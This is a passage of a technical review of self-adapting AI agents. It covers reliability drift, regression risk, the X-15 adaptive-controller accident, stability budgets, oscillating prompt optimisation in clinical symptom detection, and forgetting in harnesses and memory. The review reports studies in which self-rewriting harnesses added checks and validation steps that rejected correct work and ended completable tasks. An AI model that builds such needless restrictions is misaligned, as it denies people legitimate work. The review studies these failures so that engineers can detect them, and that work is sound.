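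*Past performance predicts future performance.* A company may give an agent more freedom after six good months, as it would a new employee. The best measurements of how long such a record stays informative come from an ordinary agent that engineers maintain. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that interviews job applicants by video. Human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. From the movement between batches, Zhang and Esposito estimated how fast uncertainty about the agent's reliability grows once the evaluations stop. The number of weeks until it reaches the size of a change the company cares about is

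$$s = \frac{D^2 - P}{q}$$

where $D$ is the size of that change, $P$ is the variance that remains after the last evaluation, and $q$ is the variance added each week by movement that the company's change log does not explain. They set $D$ to 0.20 standard deviations, the shift around the largest software release. The weekly movement was 0.086 standard deviations, so $q$ was about 0.0074, and the result was about five weeks. After that, the company could no longer have ruled out a change as large as the one around its biggest release.

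This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of 1 to 21 weeks, because fourteen batches are too few to measure the weekly movement accurately. The formula also assumes gradual movement, but the reliability score moved in a few jumps. Scores also depended on the reviewer. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's whole improvement over the period, and when the stricter one joined, the raw scores hid that improvement. An AI judge can cause the same problem when its developer updates it. Self-adaptation would add another source of movement to those Zhang and Esposito measured.

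The newest version is also not always the best. Alibaba's sports agent improved from 78.2 to 89.0 over 30 rounds of changes to its harness, but its score peaked at 89.5 in version 19. The half-point drop may be noise. Even so, the last eleven rounds added changes that could each have done harm, without any net gain.

*Illustration: a year of daily updates.* Suppose that an agent commits one update a day and that each has an independent 1% chance of containing a regression that nobody notices. The chance of at least one in a year is

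$$1 - 0.99^{365} \approx 0.974$$

or about 97%. The chance passes 50% after 69 days, and it is already 13% over the fourteen updates that occur during a two-week evaluation. With one update a month, the same 1% would give only 11% in a year. To keep the yearly chance below 5% with daily updates, the operator would have to reduce the risk of each one to about 1 in 7,100. Real regressions are not independent, since one faulty procedure for writing notes can spoil many of them, so the figures show how fast small risks add up and do not forecast any particular system.

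*A fault can be traced to a release.* When a conventional program starts to fail, engineers look at the latest release and can often reverse it. Tracing a change in behavior to a release was already difficult for the interviewing agent. Its largest jump in reliability, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the last release to production. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether someone had made an unlogged change to a setting, the vendor had changed the model without renaming it, or the mix of applicants had shifted.

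In a self-adapting agent, a fault may develop over a chain of small steps. For example, a supervisor might allow one customer a refund without a photograph of the damage. The agent records the case, a later clean-up merges it with similar cases into general advice, and the agent then writes a skill that skips the photograph. The supervisor's decision was proper, and the final refund follows the agent's current procedure. The error occurred during the clean-up, which turned an exception into a rule. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend tracing how a stored item's role changes from step to step.

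Saved versions help operators find when some faults began. If the operator keeps a copy for every day of the year, nine tests are enough to search all 365, because each test halves the number of versions left to check. This works when the fault has a single starting point and appears reliably in the test, but not when the behaviour develops gradually or depends on live data that nobody saved.

### What carries over from frequent software releases

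Many engineers would find this less alarming, because large web services already release new code many times a day without a two-week evaluation each time. Automated tests run on every change. The team then releases the new version to a small share of users (a canary release), watches for errors, and either extends the release or returns to the old version. On this view, self-adapting agents need the same practices, applied consistently.

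Much of existing engineering practice carries over. Cursor runs each new version of Composer against a set of tests before release and has compared versions on live users. Alibaba's team replays recorded work to check proposed edits to its harness. Neither practice depends on who wrote the change. Rollback carries over too, but *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* specifies that it must restore memory and policies as well as code. If the shop restores last week's program but keeps this week's notes, it gets a combination it may never have run before.

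Canary release needs adjusting for self-adapting agents, because the version on trial must stay unchanged long enough to be compared with the old one. If both agents keep writing notes during the trial, they will come to differ for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Canary release also needs many users. Cursor can detect a difference of two or three per cent in users' reactions, but a shop with a hundred complaints a day would need weeks or months to detect an effect of that size.

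Other practices work less well without a human author. A reviewer judges an edit partly by what the programmer meant to do, and the programmer writes new tests because she knows which behaviour she has changed. An agent can give a written reason for its edit, but that reason may be a poor guide to side effects. In Agentic Harness Engineering, the editing agent foresaw few of the tasks that its changes broke. Existing tests also reflect failures that people anticipated, while an agent that learns from feedback may fail in a new way. Cursor had a test suite, but Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with catching Composer's decline in editing.

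Frequent software releases show that a team can manage rapid change when it knows what each change is for and gives every user the same version. Self-adapting agents can meet both conditions if a person approves each edit to a shared set of skills, as at Warp. If an agent writes its own notes separately for each customer, the team doesn't know what each change is for, and customers end up with different versions.

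## When does self-adjustment make a system oscillate or diverge?

Whether a feedback loop settles depends largely on its gain, which is how strongly it responds to an error. Suppose the online shop's refund rate is 10 points above target and the customer-service agent corrects it once a week. If each correction removes half the error, the error goes from 10 to 5 to 2.5. If each correction is one and a half times the error, the rate overshoots the target but still settles, with the error going from 10 to −5 to 2.5. At two and a half times, the error goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5 and keeps growing. Old information makes the loop more likely to become unstable. With current figures, the error eventually settles if each correction is less than twice the error, but with week-old figures, the correction must be less than one times the error.

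Engineers can choose and test the gain of a fixed controller, but a controller that tunes itself may change its gain during operation. Aircraft designers learned early that this can go wrong.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. Its response to the controls changed greatly with speed and altitude, so no single gain suited a whole flight. One of the three aircraft therefore carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, explains that the controller monitored the frequencies at which engineers expected instability, lowering the gain when it detected oscillation there and raising it otherwise. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the other two. But the rule also kept the gain close to the point where oscillation begins.

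*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs this aircraft's 65th flight, flown by Major Michael Adams on 15 November 1967. A minute after launch, electrical arcing from an experiment on the wingtip disturbed the aircraft's systems. The aircraft slowly drifted off its heading and, three minutes after the arcing began, entered a spin. Adams recovered after three revolutions, but the aircraft was now in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. After another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up, and Adams died.

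*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the only fatal flight accident of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. The controller, the MH-96, was one of several causes. Managers had not required environmental tests of the onboard experiment, and ground staff kept telling the pilot, Adams, that he looked good after signs of trouble had appeared. Still, Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation, but Adams had to remember to do this under an extremely high workload.

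Dydek and colleagues built a computer model of the aircraft and reproduced much of the accident by cutting the effectiveness of one control surface by 80%. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same failure, and they concluded that with it every X-15 flight would have ended safely. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because the 80% loss was their guess at the effect of the electrical fault and they had designed the new controller to handle this kind of loss.

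### Stability proofs and what they left out

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved several adaptive control methods stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined the assumptions behind these proofs. The proofs required the designer to know the system's "relative degree", roughly the number of stages of lag between input and output. In practice, every physical system has some fast behaviour that the designer's model leaves out, and small disturbances such as the hum of mains electricity are always present.

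Rohrs and colleagues took a controller designed for a system with one lag and simulated it on this system:

$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u$$

Here $u$ is the input, $y$ is the output, and $s$ is the standard symbol for a rate of change. The first factor is the slow response included in the design, and the second is a fast response left out of it. When the input changes slowly, $s$ is close to zero and the second factor is close to 1, so the omission looks harmless.

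The simulated system received a constant command and a small, regular disturbance. Its output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, but one of the controller's settings kept drifting until the system became unstable. The reason lies in the rule for adjusting the settings. The controller changes each setting $k$ at a rate proportional to the error $e$ multiplied by a measured signal $w$. A disturbance that oscillates at frequency $\omega$ shows up in both. If $e = a\sin\omega t$ and $w = b + c\sin\omega t$, their product averages

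$$\overline{we} = \frac{ac}{2}$$

because $\sin^2$ averages one half and the other term averages zero. This average never vanishes, so $k$ keeps moving in one direction. The controller treats an error it cannot remove as a reason for further adjustment.

In these simulations, a smaller disturbance only delayed the failure, and a short test would not reveal it. The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so a disturbance one tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to cause instability.

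The shop's agent could drift in a similar way. Some customers will complain whatever the shop does. If the agent responds to every complaint by making the advice in its notes slightly more generous, the advice will keep moving towards larger refunds even while the agent's satisfaction score stays level. To detect this, the operator has to track the advice as well as the score.

The result caused a long dispute. When Rohrs and colleagues published it in a journal in 1985, the editor noted that it had already "spurred much discussion" and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. Later researchers found remedies for some systems. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, proves robustness to unmodelled dynamics when the adjustable settings are kept inside a fixed boundary. The proof covers linear systems whose dynamics do not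 change over time and whose complete state the controller can measure.

### Agency as authority to change the controller

An AI agent can change more than a few numerical settings. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define agency as the authority to change, during operation, the parameters, strategy, workflow and goals that determine a system's actions. They distinguish this from autonomy, which means acting without outside intervention. A thermostat with a fixed rule is autonomous but has no agency.

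They describe five levels of agency, each including the powers of the levels below it. At level 1 everything is fixed. At level 2 the agent updates its memory and parameters, as when the shop's agent writes notes. At level 3 it also chooses among tools or strategies its designers provided, such as a strict and a generous refund policy. At level 4 it can rearrange its workflow, for example by adding a fraud check before each refund. At level 5 it can revise its goals and create new designs, so it might decide to aim for fewer repeat complaints instead of faster replies. The scale also counts temporary choices within a session, so it covers more than self-adaptation.

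A system can become unstable when it switches between strategies that are each stable on their own. Suppose one steering controller quickly returns a car to the centre of its lane, while another first straightens the wheels and corrects the position later. Either works if it has time to finish, but rapid switching can interrupt both before their corrections take effect.

Eslami and Yu measure how far the system is from rest with a quantity $V$. While one strategy is running, $V$ shrinks at a rate of at least $\gamma$. Each strategy has its own version of $V$, so the same physical state may count as further from rest after a switch, by a factor of at most $\nu$. If the system stays in the new strategy for a dwell time $\tau$, then

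$$V_{\text{after}} \le \nu e^{-\gamma\tau}\,V_{\text{before}}$$

The right-hand side is smaller than $V_{\text{before}}$ only if $\tau > \ln\nu/\gamma$. With a decay rate $\gamma$ of 0.5 per second and a switching factor $\nu$ of 2, the dwell time $\tau$ must exceed about 1.4 seconds. After one second, $V$ could still be up to 21% larger than before the switch, but after two seconds it must be at least 26% smaller.

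Adapting the parameters at the same time uses up some of the decay. If this costs $L_\theta\rho$, the rule becomes

$$\tau > \frac{\ln\nu}{\gamma - L_\theta\rho}$$

| Adaptation cost (per second) | Remaining decay rate (per second) | Dwell time must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 seconds |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.5 seconds |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 13.9 seconds |
| 0.5 | 0 | No dwell time carries a guarantee |

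The rule sets a minimum average time between switches, so a short burst of switches is acceptable if a period with fewer switches follows. When the parameters adapt faster, the system must switch less often, and the required dwell time rises steeply as the remaining decay rate approaches zero.

### The stability budget

The full condition adds the costs of delay, changes of workflow and changes of goal. Eslami and Yu call it a stability budget:

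$$\beta\bar\tau + L_\theta\rho + L_d\eta + \frac{\ln\nu_\sigma}{\tau_\sigma} + \frac{\ln\nu_c}{\tau_c} < \gamma$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | Decay rate of disturbances while parameters, goals and strategy stay fixed |
| $\beta\bar\tau$ | Cost of delay: the longest total delay, $\bar\tau$, times the cost of each second, $\beta$ |
| $L_\theta\rho$ | Cost of adaptation: the maximum speed of parameter change, $\rho$, times the sensitivity of $V$ to it, $L_\theta$ |
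| $L_d\eta$ | Cost of goal or design change: its maximum speed, $\eta$, times the sensitivity of $V$ to it, $L_d$ |
| $\ln\nu_\sigma/\tau_\sigma$ | Cost of switching strategy: $\nu_\sigma$ is the largest jump in $V$ at a switch, and $\tau_\sigma$ the average dwell time |
| $\ln\nu_c/\tau_c$ | Cost of reconfiguring the workflow, with its own jump factor $\nu_c$ and average dwell time $\tau_c$ |

All these effects reduce the same decay rate. If one team approves faster learning, another adds a slow search tool and a third allows more frequent changes of strategy, each change may be within a safe range while their combined effect exceeds what the decay rate can offset. In the example above, where adaptation reduces the decay rate by 0.3, a delay that reduces it by a further 0.1 would double the required dwell time to 6.9 seconds.

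#### Enforcing dwell time with hysteresis

A designer can enforce the dwell time with a timer, or use hysteresis, which means setting different thresholds for switching in each direction. A heating thermostat might switch on at 19 degrees and off at 21. If it used 20 degrees for both, tiny fluctuations could make it switch constantly.

Eslami and Yu prove that hysteresis guarantees a minimum dwell time if the score that triggers switching changes at a limited rate. If the thresholds are at $+h$ and $-h$ and the score moves by at most $M$ per second, at least $2h/M$ seconds must pass between switches. The shop could adopt its generous policy when complaints exceed 8% and return to the strict policy only when they fall below 4%. If the complaint rate changes by at most one point a week, each policy will last at least four weeks. In a small shop, however, one bad day could move the rate across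 the whole gap, so the shop would need to average complaints over a longer period or add a timer.

#### The simulation

Eslami and Yu tested the budget on a simulated system with two state variables and two strategies, without a language model. Its decay rate was 0.609 and its switching factor was 2.2, which gives a minimum dwell time of 1.30 seconds without adaptation or delay. They report the measured boundary as about 1.2 seconds in the text and about 1.35 seconds in a figure caption. A boundary of 1.35 would make the system unstable at dwell times between 1.30 and 1.35 seconds, where the theory guarantees stability, so at least one of the estimates must be slightly off.

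Two runs then combined adaptation, delay and switching. With slow adaptation, a delay of 0.03 seconds and a dwell time of 4 seconds, the stability margin left after the penalties for all three was +0.217, and the system settled. With fast adaptation, a delay of 0.20 seconds and a dwell time of 0.4 seconds, the margin was −4.662, and the system diverged. Both results agree with the theory, but the second run was far outside the stable range. Its adaptation penalty alone was more than four times the decay rate, so the run is weak evidence of how well the formula works near the boundary.

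#### How far the budget applies to language-model agents

A system that meets the condition will settle if the condition's assumptions hold, but one that exceeds the budget may settle too. One important assumption is that the adjustable parameters stay within a bounded set, which failed in the simulations by Rohrs and colleagues. Staying within the budget therefore rules out that kind of parameter drift only if the designer enforces the bounds separately.

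Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to estimate for language models. The shop could estimate a decay rate from its own history. If half the excess in refunds disappears within two weeks of a courier strike, the rate is about 0.35 per week. Finding $L_\theta$ is harder because the shop would need to know the largest effect any new note could have, and a single sentence can reverse a policy.

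The theory also assumes that the system should return to a state of rest. This assumption fits a vehicle or a power grid, but an agent that drafts contracts has no obvious equivalent. For a shop's agent, a refund rate can serve as that state, although the right rate may change when the shop's products do. For office agents, the budget is more useful as design advice than as a formula. They should learn more slowly if strategies change often, and wait longer between changes if feedback arrives late.

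### Oscillation in a clinical text task

The clearest measurements of oscillation in a language-model system that rewrites its own instructions come from a hospital study, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026). It examined Pythia, a system that decides whether a doctor's note mentions a symptom. The researchers used 400 notes, each from a different patient and labeled by clinicians. Pythia developed its instructions on 200 notes, and the researchers checked them on the other 200. The symptoms were shortness of breath (in 23% of notes), chest pain (12%), and brain fog from Long COVID (3%).

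Pythia began with only the symptom's name and ran for seven rounds, using the Llama 3.1 70B model throughout. In each round, it classified the notes and measured sensitivity (the share of real cases it found) and specificity (the share of other notes it correctly ruled out). It then chose one measure that was below target, wrote critiques of the mistakes that lowered it, and revised its instructions. If a revision lowered the overall score on the development notes, Pythia returned to the previous instructions and used the failed ones as an example of what to avoid.

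Even with this safeguard, sensitivity for brain fog swung between 1.0 and 0.0 on the validation notes. A revision that improved specificity went too far and made the system miss real cases, and the next corrections also overshot. In rounds 3 and 6 the system found no cases, yet its accuracy was still between 95% and 97%, because only 3% of notes contain the symptom and always answering "no" is right about 97% of the time.

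This failure shows up in the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged notes that are real cases. Between the first and last rounds, it fell from 0.25 to 0.09 for brain fog, from 0.72 to 0.60 for chest pain and from 0.75 to 0.41 for shortness of breath. Cagan and colleagues report greater instability for rarer symptoms. Brain fog did have the worst swings, but shortness of breath, the most common symptom, lost a larger share of its score than chest pain.

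They tried two remedies. One was a "guiding agent" that watched the scores and told Pythia to change direction when a round brought no improvement. This reduced the swings on the development notes, but the instructions came to fit those notes too closely. For brain fog, the guided system's best development score was 0.47, but its validation score was 0.00. Shortness of breath still scored 0.75 on validation. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary by the same research group, states that guidance intensified the oscillations, but the paper reports the opposite for the development notes.

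The second remedy was a "selector agent", which waited until all seven rounds had finished and picked the version with the best development score. It chose the first round for all three symptoms. This avoided the later collapses but discarded six rounds of self-adjustment. It also missed a better version for brain fog, the second round, which scored 0.44 on validation. Selection depends on the quality of the test, and this test was poor because it had so few positive notes.

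#### How far the result generalises

At 3%, each half of the data contained only about six cases of brain fog, so each case changed sensitivity by about 17 percentage points. The study also covered one hospital and one model, which was already old in 2026. Other systems, such as Alibaba's sports agent, have improved over many more rounds.

The pattern is most likely to recur where important cases are rare and correcting one kind of mistake causes another. For example, if 3% of the shop's refund requests are fraudulent, an agent that learns from small batches may alternate between flagging every request and flagging none, and its overall accuracy will look best when it flags none. Larger batches and separate counts for each kind of mistake would make this easier to see. A fixed dwell time would also stop the agent from reacting to every batch, though Cagan and colleagues did not test one.

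### Several adjusting systems at once

Two systems can push each other into oscillation even if each behaves sensibly alone. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a hypothetical case. A security agent mistakes a legitimate surge in web traffic for an attack and blocks it. A capacity agent detects the drop in traffic and shuts down servers. When the security agent lets the traffic through, too few servers are left to handle it. The paper prescribes hysteresis as one remedy but reports no measurements.

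The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) warned that an agent and its tools may oscillate or diverge if both adapt at once, and found no work that had systematically measured this. Related experiments appeared in 2026, but on simpler systems.

*Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) ran two agents on a 5G network with simulated radio links. One agent reserved more capacity for a group of users whenever their messages were delayed. The other treated spare capacity as waste and lowered the network's total limit to save energy, which could cause delays again. Neither agent had information about the other. With both active, the total limit moved by an average of 8.4 units out of 51 after an initial settling period. An arbiter that checked every proposed change reduced the average movement to 0.4 units.

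The arbiter accepted a change only if it fit within the available capacity, exceeded a minimum size, and came at least 8 seconds after the last change to the same setting. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang chose 8 seconds because a change took about 7 seconds to show up in the agents' observations. An agent that acts sooner may be correcting an error that its last action already fixed. The capacity rule accounted for 537 of the 548 rejections, and the waiting rule accounted for the other 11.

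Several details weaken the case that interaction caused the swings. The experiment never ran the energy agent alone, although only that agent could move the total limit. In two of the five runs with both agents active, the limit did not move during the second surge in traffic. The protected users' messages missed their delay target more often with the arbiter (92.9% of measurements) than without it (84.5%). Both agents followed fixed rules and adjusted the network rather than themselves, so the experiment concerns interacting feedback more than self-adaptation.

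*When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (Li, 2026) describes a satellite simulation in which a learning program divided bandwidth among 19 beams. A second system changed the weights in the program's reward, which set how much goals such as speed or fairness counted. On unfamiliar traffic, the network carried 342 megabits per second when the weights stayed almost constant and 103 when the second system kept changing them to suit conditions. The learner had to start settling again after each change. When a fine-tuned language model chose the weights, the network carried only 45 megabits per second because the weights oscillated.

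Li also tried limiting the second system to one change per 1,000 steps, with smooth transitions. The system carried 35 megabits per second with the limit and 83 without it, so an arbitrarily chosen dwell time can reduce throughput. Li notes that the learner needed stable rewards for thousands of steps, so 1,000 may still have been too few. On familiar traffic, systems that changed the weights only four or five times did slightly better than fixed weights, which suggests that occasional changes are harmless. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem among cooperating learners. When a language model revises their rewards every episode, the goal changes faster than they can learn.

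Eslami and Yu point out that no single agent can generally check the stability budget if different agents control learning, delay and switching. They suggest a shared budget or a supervisor that regulates all of them. If the shop buys its refund agent from one supplier and its fraud agent from another, neither supplier can see how fast the other's agent is changing, so the shop has to control how fast both change.

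## Do agents keep old abilities as they adapt to new work?

An agent can settle after every disturbance and still lose abilities. Suppose the online shop's customer-service agent spends January on Christmas returns and fills its notes and instructions with advice about them. When customers go back to asking about late parcels, it may answer those questions worse than it did in November.

Any system that learns risks losing old abilities. If it changes easily, new learning can damage what it learned before, and if it resists change, it learns little. Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg discussed this stability-plasticity dilemma, in which "stability" means retention, in a 1987 paper on neural networks. Researchers call a severe loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in networks that learned one task after another.

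### Forgetting with and without changes to the weights

In a neural network, the same weights serve many tasks, so training on one task moves numbers that others depend on. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, estimate the damage from a small update. If the weights already suit the old tasks as well as any nearby values would, the error on those tasks rises by about

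$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g$$

Here $g$ is the direction of change that the new task favours, $\eta$ sets the size of the update, and $H$ measures how sharply the old error grows in each direction. Doubling $\eta$ quadruples the increase in the old error. An update does little harm if it changes only weights that the old tasks don't depend on.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines a training method that tries random changes to a model's weights and moves towards those that score well. Models trained this way did nearly as well on mathematics and reasoning as models trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, but they lost far more of their earlier abilities. The updates to their weights were also orders of magnitude larger and spread over more of the weights than those from reinforcement learning.

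An agent whose weights never change cannot forget in this way, but its old and new tasks still share a harness. A new instruction, check or workflow step therefore also applies to old tasks unless it is restricted to new ones. Yu and colleagues let a system rewrite the workflow of a customer-service agent as it moved from simple airline, retail and telecom cases to complex ones. The system kept adding validation steps, each of which made sense for some difficult case. Together, these steps rejected valid actions and ended cases that the agent could have completed. When the system was also reminded of the original workflow's goals and output rules, the final agent scored 52.8% on the simple cases, compared with 41.8% without the reminders. Both agents had already adapted, so the difference shows how much the reminders helped, not how much performance was lost in total.

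Agents can lose abilities even if nobody rewrites anything. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) only added tools, skills and specialist agents to a harness, in stages. Agents got worse at tasks they had solved before. Everything those tasks required was still there, but the agents now had to pick it out from a larger collection.

### Bug repair, test writing and new features

The largest measured losses come from Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, published in November 2026. They began with a simple coding agent and improved its harness with two existing methods, Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE). The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stayed the same throughout. There were three kinds of work:

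- repairing bugs (50 tasks sampled from SWE-Bench)
- writing tests that expose a bug (50 tasks from SWT-Bench)
- adding new features (30 tasks from FeatureBench)

Zhao and colleagues first used each method to adapt the harness to one kind of work, running Meta-Harness for five rounds and AHE for nine. They then took the best harness from those rounds, adapted it to a second kind of work for five more rounds, and measured it again on the first. With three kinds of work, there were six possible orders.

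In the first stage, the bug repair score rose from 82% to 94% with Meta-Harness and to 96% with AHE, and the test writing score rose from 82% to 100% with both methods. The second stage reversed much of these gains in almost every task order.

| Earlier work | Later work | Method | Score on earlier work before | Score after five more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | New features | Meta-Harness | 94% | 32% |
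| Bug repair | New features | AHE | 96% | 68% |
| Bug repair | Test writing | Meta-Harness | 94% | 2% |
| Bug repair | Test writing | AHE | 96% | 0% |
| Test writing | New features | Meta-Harness | 100% | 62% |

Agents that moved from bug repair to test writing lost 98 to 100% of their bug repair score. Losses were generally smaller between bug repair and new features, which both require changes to source code. Even so, Meta-Harness fell to 32%, below the 82% that the agent had scored before any adaptation, so it had lost abilities it started with as well as those it had gained.

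#### How a submission check blocks correct work

To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues compared the harness code before and after the second stage and read 520 records of the agent at work. Of the tasks that went from passing to failing, they attributed 87.1% to conflicts between checks, 8.2% to conflicts between workflows and 0.6% to rules about time and effort.

The most damaging conflict concerned what the agent may submit. To repair a bug, an agent has to change the source code. To write a test, it should submit only a test file, which must fail on the faulty program and pass on the fixed one. While adapting to test writing, the harness gained a check that runs before every submission and rejects any change outside the test files. This suits test writing, but if the agent then receives a bug report, the check rejects even a correct fix, because the fix changes the source code. Adapting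 to the two tasks in the opposite order reversed the rule.

When Zhao and colleagues added only this check to the best bug-repair harness, the score dropped from 96% to zero. A workflow learned from feature writing lowered the score from 96% to 66% and more than tripled the time per task. The score fell partly because the workflow blocked commands that fetch outside resources. The time-and-effort rules left the score at 96% but made the agent 79% slower.

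"Forgetting" is a slightly misleading word for the submission conflict, because the model can still repair bugs and deleting one check should restore most of the score.

The 87.1% also depends on the choice of tasks. Task orders that involved test writing usually produced the most failures, and those are the only orders in which the submission rule differs. In a set of more similar tasks, workflow conflicts would probably make up a larger share.

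### How much the design inflates the losses

The experiment used the same tasks for adaptation and scoring, and the second stage started with the harness that had scored best on them. This inflates the score before the drop, since some of the gain may be luck or overfitting to those tasks. However, it cannot explain most of the loss. Meta-Harness gained 12 points on bug repair and then lost 62, so even if none of the gain was real, the agent ended 50 points below its starting level.

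The order of the tasks probably inflates the effect more. Old tasks never came back during the second stage, so the methods had no way to detect that a new check was rejecting every bug fix. A coding agent given a mix of tasks would run into the problem at its next bug report. But some real work arrives in long blocks. For example, Alibaba's sports agent gets different questions in the playoffs than in the offseason.

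The test-writing tasks originally all used the same sentence pattern. When Zhao and colleagues left it in place, Meta-Harness added a branch to the harness that required the agent to submit a test if the request matched the pattern and source code otherwise. This kept both rules, much as separate harnesses for separate tasks would. Zhao and colleagues then reworded the requests to remove the shortcut, and such branches no longer appeared. The change was sound, because the branch relied on a phrase and would have failed on requests worded differently. But many real systems label the type of request, and in those the near-total losses should be easier to avoid.

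The small samples and the single model make the results less certain but don't clearly inflate them. Each bug-repair task is worth two points, and a fall from 47 solved tasks to 16 is much too large to be chance. The feature results are less precise, since AHE's best harness solved only nine of the 30 tasks. A stronger model might notice that a check doesn't suit the task, but it would still have to get past the check.

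### Smaller losses on new test tasks

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and Mila, tested agents on tasks they had not practised. It compared Meta-Harness with GEPA, which rewrites part of the system prompt, and ReasoningBank, which stores lessons and retrieves the one most similar to the current request. The agents worked through four sequences of database questions, software requests and simulated science experiments. Learning other work lowered their scores on each kind of task by an average of 1.9 to 4.3 points, depending on the method. With all three methods, the agents still ended with a higher average score than the unadapted agent.

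The losses were greatest where similar requests called for opposite behaviour. Some software requests lacked a necessary detail, so the agent had to ask for it, while others were complete and the agent lost credit for needless questions. After GEPA adapted the agent to the incomplete requests, it asked for the missing detail in 29.8% of them and its score on them rose by 15.5 points. After GEPA then adapted it to the complete requests, it asked in 11.2% of the incomplete ones and kept 2.5 points of the gain. Meta-Harness showed a similar reversal, and the agent's score on the incomplete requests fell by 15.2 points, the largest loss in the study.

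This is the same kind of conflict as the one over submissions, but it caused much less damage, probably because the conflicting rules were written advice, which a model can ignore. The requests in this study also came with instructions on how to submit an answer, and none of the methods could edit those instructions.

Mixing old and new tasks did not reliably help. When the tasks in the longest sequence arrived in random order, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because lessons about different tasks had to share limited space in one prompt. Meta-Harness's gain rose slightly, from 0.8 points to 1.9. Seeing old tasks regularly would reveal a check that blocks them completely, but the prompt still wouldn't have room for every lesson.

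A small average loss can also hide severe losses in a few cases. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated trading market, where each learned one kind of situation and then three others. An agent that used a method called SkillOpt got worse at the first situation in 20.8% of tests. An agent that learned nothing also scored worse the second time in 23.6% of tests, because its results varied. But when the SkillOpt agent's score fell, it fell by 5.6 points on average, compared with 3.1 for the agent that learned nothing. Most of the remaining methods lost less than the agent that learned nothing, though several had also learned little that they could lose.

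### Memory that gets worse with rewriting

An agent that rewrites its memory can lose abilities even if the work stays the same. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an early example, in which the model rewrote all its notes after each task. At step 60 the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no notes. The paper calls this context collapse and proposes storing lessons as separate numbered items to prevent it. The model suggests additions, and an ordinary program merges them into the list, so a single bad rewrite cannot erase everything.

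Later work found a slower decline. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 first solved 19 visual puzzles without memory. It then went through the same puzzles repeatedly, with the correct solutions available, and updated a file of general lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved about 53% of them. When it wrote the lessons in one pass over all the puzzles, it still solved every one.

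When the test puzzles are ones the model has already solved, some decline is likely by chance. Ten repeated runs on 33 puzzles give a better idea of the decline's size. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. Zhang, Lin and colleagues distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting, since no new kind of task displaced the old ones. The lessons became distorted because the model merged puzzles that only looked alike and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied.

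More capable agents also improved and then declined when they managed their own memory. With GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, so the agent kept some of its gain.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the agent updated its memory. Accuracy was 43.2% when GPT-5.4 could rewrite old lessons, 64.0% when it could only add and delete them, and 76.6% when it kept the original records of its work and wrote no lessons. But these records grow with every case, and eventually the model cannot read them all.

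Facts can change in the same way. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracked memories through repeated rewriting and found growing errors about when events happened and whether they were planned, uncertain or complete. A note that one of the shop's customers might return a parcel could become a note that the customer has returned it, and the agent would then issue a refund. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that such errors grow faster than the number of rewrites, because each faulty summary also affects the next. Scheduled clean-ups such as Anthropic's dreaming carry this risk if each run starts from the previous run's output, although developers can go back to an earlier version of the memory.

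### Agents that adapted with little forgetting

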